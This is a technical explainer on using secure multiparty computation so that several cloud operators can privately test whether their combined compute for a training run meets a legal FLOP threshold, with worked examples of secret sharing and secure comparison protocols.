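# Testing in secret whether several operators' combined compute reaches a threshold

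## Why adding private figures is easy and comparing them is hard

Secure multiparty computation is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a result from their private data without sharing that data. It could be used in overseeing artificial intelligence, where some rules attach duties to the use of large amounts of computing power. Those rules measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as an addition or a multiplication.

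Suppose n operators, meaning cloud or data-center companies, each hold a private figure for compute used. Let x_i be operator i's figure, S the sum of all n figures, and T a public threshold. A regulator wants to know whether S reaches T. It should learn only the threshold bit b, which is 1 if S is at least T and 0 otherwise, without learning the total or any operator's figure.

The combined total matters because customers can split their work among providers. They can start training a model at one provider and finish at another, or rent from several at once and synchronize the work over the network. Four portions of 3 × 10^25 FLOP make 1.2 × 10^26, which exceeds a limit of 10^26, though no single provider's records show a total near it. As a partial remedy for sequential splitting, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024), a study of cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation,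 suggests that providers estimate the rate of computation as well as the total, since a customer renting at frontier speed can be noticed early. This helps less when the customer splits the job in parallel, because the rate at each provider is then low too.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) face the same gap in export control. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, they propose auditing the compute that a cloud provider supplies to each customer, but concede that these audits would probably need a platform for sharing information among providers, like those banks use against fraud. Billing records are the most readily available source of compute data, but they are not enough on their own because each provider's records cover only that provider, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

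### The trusted party that a protocol has to imitate

The problem would be trivial if there were a party that everyone trusted. Each operator would privately send it x_i. The party would add the figures to get S, compare S with T, tell the regulator b and delete the rest.

Cryptographers call this imaginary arrangement the ideal functionality. They define a protocol as secure if a dishonest participant can learn or do no more by attacking it than they could with the trusted party. A secure protocol therefore gives the same guarantees as the trusted party. The figures stay secret because only b is revealed, b is calculated correctly, and each operator must fix its figure without seeing anyone else's.

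An accounting firm could play this role in practice, but by holding everybody's data it would become a new and better-informed body that somebody has to watch. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, by Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, calls this the recursive oversight problem. The paper also describes a "bundling problem", using the example of a driver's licence, which reveals height and eye colour even when someone only needs to check an age. Similarly, an operator that hands over x_i to settle whether S reaches T reveals more than the question requires.

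The definition does not guarantee that the inputs are true. The trusted party accepts whatever figures it receives, so if an operator submits half its true figure, the trusted party computes correctly on a false input. A secure protocol would do the same. Ansari observes that compute rules in the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported figures. Secure computation by itself does not remove that reliance.

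The bit itself also reveals some information. If b = 0, the regulator can infer that every x_i is below T. An operator that learns b can subtract its own figure from T to get a bound on the others' combined total. No protocol can prevent this, since the trusted party would have released the same bit.

### From two millionaires to n operators

In 1982, Andrew Yao posed the original comparison problem, in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing what they own. His first solution worked through every value that the wealth could take, so the computation grew exponentially with the length of the numbers. This is manageable for fortunes between one and ten million, counted in whole millions, but not for numbers of 64 binary digits, of which there are about 1.8 × 10^19. Later methods need far less computation, but the millionaires' name is still in use. *SecONNds*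 (2025), a system for running a neural network on images that the server cannot see, has a "millionaires' protocol" as its comparison step.

For two operators, the threshold question is a form of the millionaires' problem. The sum x_1 + x_2 is at least T exactly when x_1 is at least T − x_2, so the operators need to compare x_1, which the first knows, with T − x_2, which the second can calculate.

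This trick fails with three operators because, however they rearrange the inequality, at least one side combines two operators' figures, and nobody knows that number. The operators need a way to hold S jointly without any of them knowing it.

### Adding without talking

Additive secret sharing splits a number into random parts that add up to the number modulo some fixed value, so that any incomplete set of parts reveals nothing about it. For example, three operators have the figures 12, 30 and 25, and the modulus is 256, so counting starts again at 0 after 255. Each operator splits its figure into two parts and sends one to computing server A and the other to computing server B. Operator 1 draws a random number from 0 to 255, say 150, and sends it to A. It sends B the difference, 12 − 150 = −138, which is 118 modulo 256. The other two operators do the same with their figures.

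| | Private figure | Part sent to server A | Part sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | 12 | 150 | 118 |
| Operator 2 | 30 | 77 | 209 |
| Operator 3 | 25 | 36 | 245 |
| Sum modulo 256 | 67 | 7 | 60 |

Server A holds only random draws, so it cannot infer operator 1's figure. Server B cannot infer it from 118 either, because for each possible figure, exactly one draw would have produced 118, and all draws are equally likely.

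Now each server adds up its own column, without exchanging messages with the other. A gets 7, B gets 60, and 7 + 60 = 67, which is S. This works because adding the table by columns gives the same total as adding it by rows. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026), a paper on screening secret drug candidates, lists the operations that servers can do without exchanging messages: adding two shared numbers, adding a public constant, and multiplying by a public constant.

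If the regulator were allowed to know S, no further step would be needed after the servers published 7 and 60, because anyone could then add them to get S.

### Why the comparison needs messages

Suppose the threshold T is 62. T is public, so server A can subtract it from its share, which gives 7 − 62 = −55, or 201 modulo 256. Server B keeps its share of 60. The two servers now hold shares of the difference S − T, which is 5, and the regulator needs only the sign of that difference.

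Computers store negative numbers in the upper half of the range. Modulo 256, −5 becomes 251, the values 0 to 127 count as non-negative, and those from 128 to 255 count as negative. The leading binary digit (the most significant bit) is therefore 1 exactly when the number is negative. So the servers need the leading bit of a number that neither of them has.

Server A cannot read it off its share. Suppose that the third operator's figure had been 15, and that it had still sent 36 to A. Then B's column would add up to 50, S would be 57, and the difference would be −5. Server A holds 201 either way. (The pairs 201 with 60 and 201 with 50 are Pentyala and colleagues' own illustration.)

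Each server could compute its share of the sum by itself, but it cannot compute a share of this answer that way. When A holds 201, a drop in B's share from 60 to 50 takes the difference from 5 to −5 and b from 1 to 0. When A holds 30, the same drop takes the difference from 90 to 80, and b stays at 1. B's contribution would therefore have to change by one in the first case and by nothing in the second. But if B worked alone, its contribution would change by the same amount in both cases, because it would see only its own share.

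Long addition shows where the dependence comes from. Binary addition works like school addition, going column by column from the right and carrying into the next column. Server A's 201 is 128 + 73, so as an eight-digit binary number it has a leading digit of 1, and its seven lower digits are worth 73. Both 60 and 50 have a leading digit of 0.

- With 60, the lower digits add up to 73 + 60 = 133. That is 128 or more, so a 1 carries into the top column, which becomes 1 + 0 + 1 and leaves the digit 0. The difference is positive.
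- With 50, they add up to 123. Nothing carries, the top digit stays 1, and the difference is negative.

The result of the comparison depends on a single carry, which can depend on every lower digit of both shares. In practice the modulus is 2^ℓ, where the bit-length ℓ is usually 32 or 64, so the carry may have to pass through as many as 63 columns of digits. These digits are split between machines that must not reveal them to each other. The main families of methods use shared binary digits, garbled circuits or function secret sharing to compute the leading digit without exposing the rest.

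### Rounds, randomness and trust

In all of these methods, the servers exchange messages in what protocol designers call rounds. In each round, every party may send messages that depend only on what it received in earlier rounds. A round takes at least as long as one trip across the network, however short the messages, so many rounds of tiny messages can be slower than one round with a large message.

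Much of the work can happen before anyone knows the inputs. In this offline phase, the parties obtain correlated randomness, which consists of random values that are related to one another in a useful way. In the online phase, they use up these values to compute on the real inputs.

The standard example is the Beaver triple. The servers hold shares of two random numbers u and v and of their product w. To multiply the secrets x and y, they reveal d = x − u and e = y − v, which look random because u and v mask x and y. Each server then computes its share of xy locally, using the identity xy = w + dv + eu + de. The multiplication takes one round of communication. Without the triple, neither server could compute the cross terms.

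A party called a dealer can make the triples and hand out the shares, which is fast and simple. But the dealer must not see the online messages. It knows u, so if it also saw x − u, it could add the two and get x. Parties who trust no dealer can generate the triples together using heavier cryptography.

How much checking a protocol needs depends on how its parties may misbehave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but studies everything it receives to learn more. A malicious party may deviate in any way, and guarding against that takes extra checks, which use more resources. Both *SecONNds* and the drug-screening system assume semi-honest parties. An operator that could lose its licence may well fit that description most of the time, but it is harder to rely on when it knows the total is over the limit and wants to hide that from the regulator.

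Additive sharing needs no assumption about an attacker's computing power, but many of the other tools do. Those tools have a security parameter κ, set here to 128, which means roughly that the best known attack takes 2^128 steps.

### Who runs the machines

In one layout, the operators compute together. Each splits its figure into n parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. With a suitable protocol, even if all the other operators pool what they have, they learn nothing about an honest operator's figure beyond what b and their own figures imply. The drawback is coordination, since ten operators need 45 pairwise connections and all ten must stay online through every round. If half or more of the operators may be corrupt, no general protocol can guarantee that everyone gets the result, and one operator may be able to halt the computation after learning the answer.

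In the other layout, operators send shares to two or three computing servers and then have nothing more to do. Pentyala and colleagues use this layout, with two servers that independent cloud companies could run. The system in Divvi Up's *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* also uses it, for sums and counts of software usage data. This layout suits companies that report once a quarter and would rather not maintain cryptographic software between reports.

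Privacy then depends entirely on the servers not colluding. Two servers that combined their columns in the table above would recover every operator's figure as well as the total. Adding a third server allows a sharing scheme in which any two can reconstruct a number. The round can then finish even if one server fails, but any two servers can also collude to recover the operators' figures.

### Whether anyone has proposed this for compute

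Searches of preprint archives and the open web found no proposal to use secure comparison for compute reporting, and no deployment of it. Either may exist outside the public literature.

Heim and colleagues come closest to proposing such a test. They write that "privacy-preserving information sharing between compute providers" could help to catch training runs broken into smaller segments, but they don't name a protocol for it there. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want declarations of compute use to pass through confidentiality-preserving technology. Under their proposal, a party would prove its own compliance to a verifier, which is a different task from computing jointly on several companies' figures. Bluemke and colleagues list secure multiparty computation and garbled circuits among the tools that AI governance could borrow. Their use cases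 range from outside scrutiny of models to markets for regulation, but do not include compute totals. Avellar and Grunewald would have providers report each customer's FLOP twice a year to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors, so the agency or the auditors would see the figures.

Slow computation is unlikely to have held the idea back. Pentyala and colleagues report an average of under 10 milliseconds per prediction, and each prediction involves many secure comparisons. That figure comes from large batches on graphics processors, with semi-honest servers and a trusted dealer whose offline work the competition did not time. A regulator might well insist on stronger assumptions, but it would need only one comparison per reporting period and could wait minutes for the result.

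## Turning a compute rule into an exact yes-or-no question

A secure comparison works on whole numbers, so the compute rule in the statute first has to be expressed in them. Before the operators split their inputs into shares, they and the regulator have to agree on what each x_i counts, over what period and in what unit. They also have to set T and decide whether a total exactly equal to T counts as crossing it. A mistake at this stage is hard to catch later because nobody sees the total and can notice that it looks odd.

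### The thresholds in force

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models (those that can do a wide range of tasks) that pose "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this class if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to fine providers since August 2, 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

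California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting both integer and floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same figure, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

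These thresholds all apply to a single model, not to the total compute a developer or operator uses. The secure sum is still relevant because when several operators host parts of the work on one model, their compute has to be added together to get the model's total.

New York's legislature first passed a rule that used a broader total. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes that version, which covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in aggregate on compute for frontier models. Under that rule, x_i would have been a dollar total across several models. The state has since repealed and replaced that text.

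US Executive Order 14110, which the government revoked in January 2025, also set a threshold for hardware. Ansari gives it as 10^20 operations per second, combined with fast networking. This threshold is a speed, so it doesn't measure how much work a cluster has done. At that speed, a cluster would need about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations.

Some researchers have proposed building limits into the chips. Ansari describes a plan by Ramiah and colleagues for tamper-proof caps that halt execution at a set number of FLOP. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. Together, such chips could certify that training a model took less than X FLOP, without revealing the exact number. The regulator would get the same kind of yes-or-no answer, but companies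 still have to develop the hardware.

### How the number can change

In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, which lets it change specified parts of a law without reopening the rest. Ansari notes that the Act has no formula for automatic adjustment, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to move to 10^26 with periodic reviews. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that, as of April, the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the existing threshold.

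California's lawmakers kept the decision about their bill's scope for themselves. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, changes to the bill removed the Attorney General's power to adjust its scope by regulation. The state's Department of Technology advises the legislature instead. New York's statute has a section on rulemaking authority, but the 10^26 figure is part of the statutory definition.

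Changing the threshold only requires subtracting a different constant in the protocol. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* leaves to other research the question of whether the threshold marks a real change in danger.

In one EU test, T depends on the original model's training compute. A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes this test and the fixed figures that replace it when the modifier cannot know or estimate the original amount. If M is the compute for the modification and C the compute for the original, the question is whether 3M − C is positive. Even if M and C are both private, the servers can compute shares of 3M − C without exchanging messages, and then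 test the sign as before.

### What goes into each figure

For a rule about one model, the operators must add up only the compute that went into that model. A cloud operator's records show customers and chips, but often not which model a customer was training. The operators therefore need a shared label for the run, such as a registration number that the developer gives each of them. Without one, they could add up everything the customer rented, but that would include the compute used to run its finished products.

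Measuring training compute takes detailed accounting, as the Commission's guidelines show. Providers count the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Providers can leave out evaluations, failed experiments with synthetic data, and training a larger model from which they distil a smaller one. They can also leave out the recomputation of activations, which are intermediate results that chips discard and calculate again to save memory.

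A cloud operator can't easily apply these exclusions, because a chip that recomputes activations looks as busy as one computing them for the first time. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) therefore distinguishes the operations that hardware executes from those that the algorithm requires. Either the developer tells each operator which jobs to count, or the regulator accepts a total that is somewhat too high.

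Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies that only host other people's models are not frontier developers under New York's law. A regulator would therefore probably need a separate legal power to make cloud operators report.

The counting period matters just as much. The Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run and including all later development by the same provider. A quarterly test of only that quarter's compute would be easy to evade. Two quarters of 6 × 10^25 FLOP would each fall below 10^26, although the model had used 1.2 × 10^26 in total. Each operator should therefore submit its running total since the pre-training run began.

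That total can also include work that hasn't finished. EU providers have to estimate their compute before the large run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. A regulator could get the same early warning by having operators submit the amount of compute the customer has booked.

### Whether equality counts

The laws in force use "greater than", although the Commission's guidelines also refer to an estimate that "meets" the threshold. In SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, the threshold was "greater than" 10^26 for training a model but "equal to or greater than" 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning one, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

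An exact tie with the threshold would almost never happen if operators counted single operations, but it can happen when they round their figures. The Commission asks for two significant figures, so every amount from 9.95 × 10^24 up to just under 1.05 × 10^25 rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, which is exactly the threshold.

The threshold bit b counts a total equal to T as a crossing. To apply a "greater than" rule to whole numbers, the servers subtract T + 1 instead of T, and nothing else changes.

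### Five operators and one training run

Suppose that five operators each host part of one training run, and that T is 10^26 FLOP.

| | Compute for the run (FLOP) | In units of 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | 3.10 × 10^25 | 310,000 |
| Operator 2 | 2.40 × 10^25 | 240,000 |
| Operator 3 | 2.05 × 10^25 | 205,000 |
| Operator 4 | 1.50 × 10^25 | 150,000 |
| Operator 5 | 0.85 × 10^25 | 85,000 |
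| Sum S | 9.90 × 10^25 | 990,000 |
| Threshold T | 10^26 | 1,000,000 |

The sum is 1% below the threshold, so b should be 0. No operator can work this out alone, since even the largest holds less than a third of T. Joint computation would be unnecessary with the EU's threshold of 10^25, or 100,000 units, because operators 1 to 4 each exceed it on their own.

Operator 1 could calculate its figure with the hardware-based formula in the Commission's guidelines, C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip and U is the average share of that speed in use. For an Nvidia H100 chip, the guidelines take H as 989 trillion operations per second and assume a U of 50%. About 8,060 such chips running for 90 days would give 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

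An operator knows N and L from its own records and H from the data sheet, but it may have to guess U. If U were actually 40%, operator 1's figure would fall to 248,000 units and the sum to 928,000.

### Choosing the unit and the bit-length

Measured in single FLOP, T has 87 binary digits, and the signed difference S − T needs one more for its sign. Ordinary processors work on 32 or 64 binary digits at a time. Measured in units of 10^20 FLOP, T is 1,000,000, which takes only 20 binary digits.

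Rounding to whole units changes the total very little. If all five operators round down, each drops less than one unit, so the total falls by less than 5 units, or 0.0005% of T. The test could then miss a total that is less than 5 units over the threshold. If they round up, rounding can't cause a missed crossing, but a total less than 5 units short could raise a false alarm. The regulator should say which way to round.

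Rounding to two significant figures would be too coarse here. It can move each of the first four figures by up to 5,000 units and the fifth by up to 500, for a total of up to 20,500 units, about twice the distance between S and T. Operators should therefore submit whole units so that rounding doesn't add to the error in their estimates, even though that error is already much larger than one unit.

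With a bit-length ℓ of 32, the servers count modulo 2^32, which is 4,294,967,296, and values above 2,147,483,647 stand for negative numbers. In the example:

- S − T = 990,000 − 1,000,000 = −10,000.
- The stored value is 4,294,967,296 − 10,000 = 4,294,957,296.
- This lies in the upper half of the range, so its leading binary digit is 1.
- b is the opposite of the leading digit, so b = 0.

If operator 5 had reported 95,000 instead of 85,000, the difference would be 0, its leading digit would be 0, and b would be 1.

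### When the numbers wrap around

Cryptographers call the numbers modulo 2^ℓ a ring. The ring with ℓ = 20 is too small, even though T fits into 20 binary digits. It has 1,048,576 values, and half of them have to stand for negative numbers, so it can represent differences only from −524,288 to 524,287.

| True sum S | S − T | Stored in a 20-bit ring | Leading digit | b | Correct b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
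| 990,000 | −10,000 | 1,038,576 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 400,000 | −600,000 | 448,576 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,600,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A small run of 400,000 units raises an alarm, and a run 60% over the threshold passes. The running example gives the correct result, so a team that tested only that example would not notice the fault. Adding one more digit would cover every sum up to about twice T.

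A 32-bit ring gives the right answer for any sum up to about 2.1 billion units, over 2,000 times T. If lawmakers raised the threshold to 10^29 FLOP, or 1 billion units, the difference between the sum and the threshold would still fit in the ring for any sum up to about 3.1 billion units.

Wrong inputs can still push the sum out of range. Suppose operator 1 mistakenly reports in units of 10^16 FLOP and enters 3,100,000,000. The sum is then far too large, but the difference falls in the upper half of the ring, so b is 0.

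A dishonest operator could do the same on purpose, for example by entering 4,294,467,296, which acts as −500,000 in this ring. Operator 1 can take at most 310,000 units off the sum by understating its own work, but a negative entry would also let it cancel compute that the others reported honestly.

Limiting the inputs solves this problem. If each of the five must lie between 0 and 400 million, their sum cannot exceed 2 billion and always fits. An operator's own software can catch accidental out-of-range inputs, but a dishonest operator could bypass it, so the servers need a way to check the range on the shares themselves.

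### A margin for estimation error

The inputs are estimates, even when the arithmetic is correct. The Commission lets providers use any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate within 30% of the reported figure. At that tolerance, the true total behind a reported sum of 990,000 units could be anywhere from 693,000 to 1,287,000. California's definition of a frontier model doesn't specify a tolerance.

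Suppose the error in the sum is normally distributed with a standard error of 50,000 units, which is 5% of T. If the true total is exactly T, the estimate will fall below T half the time, and the test will miss those cases.

A guard band reduces the misses by moving the test below the legal threshold. In a normal distribution, 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the true value. That margin is 82,250 units here, so the servers subtract 917,750 instead of 1,000,000. The test then misses a true total of exactly T only 5% of the time.

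The price is more false alarms. The table gives the chance that b = 1 for different true totals.

| True total | Test at 1,000,000 | Test at 917,750 |
|---|---|---|
| 850,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 900,000 | 2% | 36% |
| 950,000 | 16% | 74% |
| 990,000 | 42% | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1,050,000 | 84% | 99.6% |

A developer whose run actually uses 900,000 units is within the limit, but the guard band raises its chance of an alarm from 2% to 36%. To keep that chance to 5%, the developer would have to use no more than 835,500 units, which is more than 16% below the threshold. The reported sum of 990,000 in the running example would also now give b = 1.

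The standard error of the sum depends heavily on whether the operators make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, some cancel out, and a standard error of about 10.5% for each operator gives 50,000 for the sum. If all five rely on the same wrong guess about utilisation, their errors don't cancel, so the standard error of the sum rises to about 104,000 and the guard band has to be more than twice as wide. The regulator should therefore ask how the operators arrived at their figures before it sets the band.

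Treating the Commission's 30% as a hard limit widens the band further. A true total of T could then be reported as low as 1,000,000 / 1.3, or about 769,000 units, so the test would have to use that figure as its cutoff to catch every crossing. But a report of 769,000 could also come from a run that used only 538,000, little more than half the threshold.

With a guard band in place, b = 1 no longer means that a model has probably crossed the legal threshold T, and the regulator cannot tell from b alone how close the sum was to T. Legal duties still begin only above T, so b = 1 on the lower test is better used as a reason to ask for records than as a finding against the developer. A second test at T would separate some of the cases, but it would disclose more about the sum.

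## Comparing with secret shares and binary digits

The computing servers hold shares of the difference y = S − T modulo 2^ℓ. They need its leading binary digit, which is 1 when S is below T. The oldest general method gets that digit by bit-decomposition, in which the servers turn their shares of a number into separate shares of each of its binary digits. They can then compare the number with another one, digit by digit, without any server seeing the digits.

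Damgård, Fitzi and colleagues (2005), in *How to Split a Shared Secret into Shared Bits in Constant-Round*, showed that this takes a constant number of rounds, so longer numbers mean more work but no more exchanges. Damgård, Fitzi and colleagues (2006), in *Unconditionally Secure Constant-Rounds Multi-party Computation for Equality, Comparison, Bits and Exponentiation*, covered comparison as well. Their decomposition works modulo a prime number and has four steps:

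1. The servers prepare a random number r and hold separate shares of each of its digits.
2. They open y − r, which looks random.
3. They add r back column by column, using its shared digits.
4. If the result has passed the modulus, they subtract the modulus, again column by column.

The last two steps take a lot of work because carries have to pass through hidden digits. The work is usually measured by the number of multiplications of two secrets, since servers can add on their own. *Multiparty Computation for Interval, Equality, and Comparison without Bit-Decomposition Protocol* (Nishide and Ohta) recalculates the work in the 2006 method and puts each column-by-column addition at 47ℓ log2 ℓ multiplications, or 7,520 for numbers of 32 digits. A whole decomposition then takes 18,016 multiplications and 38 rounds. Comparing two secrets takes two decompositions and a digit-by-digit comparison,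 for a total of 36,640 multiplications. Comparing a secret with a public threshold would take only one decomposition and about half the work.

### Opening the difference under a mask

Nishide and Ohta noticed that the servers don't need to add r back. They can leave the masked number public, keep the digits of r as shares, and work out the answer from the two.

Suppose r is a random number from 0 to 2^ℓ − 1, and the servers hold shares of r and of each of its binary digits. Each server adds its share of r to its share of y and publishes the result. Everyone can then calculate c = y + r modulo 2^ℓ. Like a single share, c reveals nothing about y.

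Since y = c − r, the digits of y follow from ordinary subtraction. In the top column, the digit of y depends on the leading digit of c, the leading digit of r and whether the columns below had to borrow. It is 1 when an odd number of these three are 1. Writing ⊕ for this operation (exclusive or, XOR) and u for the borrow gives

leading digit of y = leading digit of c ⊕ leading digit of r ⊕ u.

The borrow u is 1 exactly when the lower ℓ − 1 digits of c form a smaller number than those of r. Everyone knows c, and the servers already hold shares of r's leading digit, so they only still need u. They have reduced a question about two sets of hidden digits to comparing a public number with a random one they prepared in advance.

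For example, working modulo 16, let S = 5 and T = 7, so that y = −2, which the servers store as 14. Server A's share of y is 9 and server B's is 5. The mask r is 11, with shares of 6 and 5. Server A publishes 9 + 6 = 15 and server B publishes 5 + 5 = 10. These sum to 25, which is 9 modulo 16.

| | Value | Leading digit | Lower three digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| c (public) | 9 | 1 | 001, worth 1 |
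| r (shared) | 11 | 1 | 011, worth 3 |

Because 1 is less than 3, the borrow is 1. The leading digit of y is 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 1, so y is negative, S is below T, and b = 0.

The borrow alone doesn't determine b. If S were 9 and the mask r were 6, then y would be 2 and c would be 8. The lower digits of c equal 0 and those of r equal 6, so the borrow is again 1. But r's leading digit is now 0, so the leading digit of y is 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0, and b = 1.

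### Finding the borrow

To compare two binary numbers, read them from the top and stop at the first position where they differ. The number with a 0 there is smaller. Malten, Ugurbil and de Vega, in *More efficient comparison protocols for MPC*, give several ways to write this rule as a formula. One, which they take from Garay, Schoenmakers and Villegas, is

u = the sum over all positions i of lt_i × (the product of eq_j over all positions j above i).

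Here lt_i is 1 if c has the smaller digit at position i, and eq_j is 1 if c and r have the same digit at position j. At most one term in the sum can be 1.

Each server can compute its shares of these indicators locally because c is public. Where c has a 0, lt is the digit of r and eq is its opposite. Where c has a 1, lt is 0 and eq is the digit of r. In the example with c = 9 and r = 11, the lower three digits give:

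| | Digit worth 4 | Digit worth 2 | Digit worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| r | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| lt | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| eq | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The top position contributes 0, the middle one 1 × 1 = 1, and the bottom one 0 × 0 × 1 = 0. The sum is 1, which is the borrow.

The products do need messages. If the servers worked through 32 digits one at a time from the bottom, they would need only 31 multiplications, but each would have to wait for the one before, so they would also need 31 rounds. A tree takes far fewer rounds. The servers join neighbouring blocks of digits two at a time using these rules:

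- lt of the joined block = lt of the upper block + eq of the upper block × lt of the lower block
- eq of the joined block = eq of the upper block × eq of the lower block

All the joins at one level can happen in the same round. The 32 digits become 16 blocks, then 8, 4, 2 and 1, which takes five rounds, or log2 ℓ. There are 31 joins with two multiplications each, but the servers never need eq for the lowest block, which saves one multiplication per round. That leaves 57, or 2ℓ − log2 ℓ − 2 in general. (The borrow itself involves only 31 digits, so the exact count is slightly lower.)

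The servers can do part of this before they know c. Malten and colleagues develop an idea from a 2009 paper by Tord Reistad, who proposed comparing two digits at a time. If the servers have already multiplied neighbouring digits of r in the offline phase, they can compute lt and eq for each pair locally. With larger blocks, they have to prepare more products. For ℓ = 32, the formulas of Malten and colleagues give:

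| Digits per block | Offline multiplications | Online multiplications | Online rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 57 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 26 | 4 |
| 4 | 88 | 11 | 3 |

Pairs need the fewest multiplications overall. The servers can also skip a multiplication whenever a block of c consists entirely of ones, since c cannot be smaller there. With pairs, this saves about two of the 26 on average. Skipping reveals nothing because c is public and random.

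### Counting modulo a prime

Many of the published protocols count modulo an odd prime p instead of 2^ℓ. Numbers above p/2 then stand for negative ones, and the leading digit no longer shows the sign. Nishide and Ohta instead find the sign of y from the last binary digit of 2y modulo p. If y is below p/2, 2y is less than p and stays even. If y is above p/2, 2y exceeds p, and subtracting the odd number p leaves an odd result.

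With p = 17, the difference −2 becomes 15. Doubling 15 gives 30, which is 13 modulo 17. Because 13 is odd, the difference is negative. A difference of 2 doubles to 4, which is even, so that difference is not negative.

The servers can also use a mask to find the last binary digit of a hidden number. If the number is 13, they could add a mask of 11 and open the sum, which is 24, or 7 modulo 17. Since 7 and 11 are both odd, the hidden number is even if the sum stayed below 17 and odd if it reached 17. Here 7 is less than 11, which means the sum reached 17, so the hidden number is odd. To learn this, the servers again have to compare a public number with a random one.

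Comparing any two secrets a and b below p takes three of these tests, on a, b and a − b. *Towards Secure Virtual Elections* (Tassa and Dery, 2024), which describes a protocol for counting votes without revealing the tally, explains that one test is enough when the number being tested is known to lie within a limited range around zero. The regulator's problem meets that condition as long as the operators' inputs stay within agreed limits.

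### Keeping the number of rounds fixed

The tree's rounds increase with ℓ, although slowly. Other protocols avoid this with a formula whose answer is the parity of a number:

φ = the sum over all positions i of lt_i × 2^(the number of positions above i where c and r differ).

At the first position where the numbers differ, the power of 2 is 2^0 = 1, so that position contributes 1 if c is smaller and 0 if it is larger. Any later position where c has the smaller digit contributes an even number. So φ is odd exactly when c is less than r. For example, if c = 4 (100) and r = 3 (011), the top position contributes 0, the middle one 2 and the bottom one 4. The total is 6, which is even, as expected when c is larger than r.

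Using powers of 2 lets the servers multiply many hidden factors at once. For three factors f1, f2 and f3, they prepare random nonzero numbers g1, g2 and g3 and open f1/g1, f2 × g1/g2 and f3 × g2/g3. In the product of the opened values, g1 and g2 cancel, leaving f1 × f2 × f3 divided by g3. Each server multiplies this by its share of g3 to get its share of f1 × f2 × f3. The method works for φ because each factor is 1 or 2. The servers couldn't use it on the eq values in the tree, because anyone could see a factor of 0 from the opened value, which would also be 0.

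Opening φ would reveal more than its parity, so the servers open it under another mask. Malten and colleagues keep φ small compared with the modulus, so the servers can use just the leading digits of the mask and of the opened number to tell whether the sum wrapped around, without another full comparison. Their protocol takes three rounds if most of the parties are honest and four otherwise.

This method suits a prime modulus, where every nonzero number has an inverse. The number 2 has no inverse modulo 2^32, so operators using the ring from the running example would need to do this step in a different number system.

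*SIM*, by Yu, Lu and colleagues, finds a hidden number's sign by looking it up in tables, which also takes a fixed number of rounds. A third party prepares the tables offline, and two servers use them online. The servers open the masked number and look up its leading block of digits in a table made for that mask. The entry means "positive", "negative" or "undetermined", and further tables settle the undetermined cases. The servers see only masked entries, because "undetermined" would suggest that the hidden number was close to a point where the sign changes. For a number with 64 binary digits, split into blocks of eight, the tables need 3,840 rows in total, whereas a single table would need 2^64. The online phase takes three rounds and 81 bits of communication.

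### What the published counts include

The counts in the table have fallen over time, but they don't all cover the same work. Those for the earliest protocols include making the random values, while those from 2009 on cover only the online phase.

| Protocol | Rounds | Multiplications | At ℓ = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damgård and colleagues, 2006 | 44 | 205ℓ + 188ℓ log2 ℓ | 36,640 |
| Nishide and Ohta, 2007 | 15 | 279ℓ + 5 | 8,933 |
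| Nishide and Ohta, one sign test | 13 | 93ℓ + 1 | 2,977 |
| Reistad, 2009 | 5 | proportional to ℓ | not given |
| Catrina and de Hoogh, 2010, fixed rounds | 3 | ℓ | 32 |
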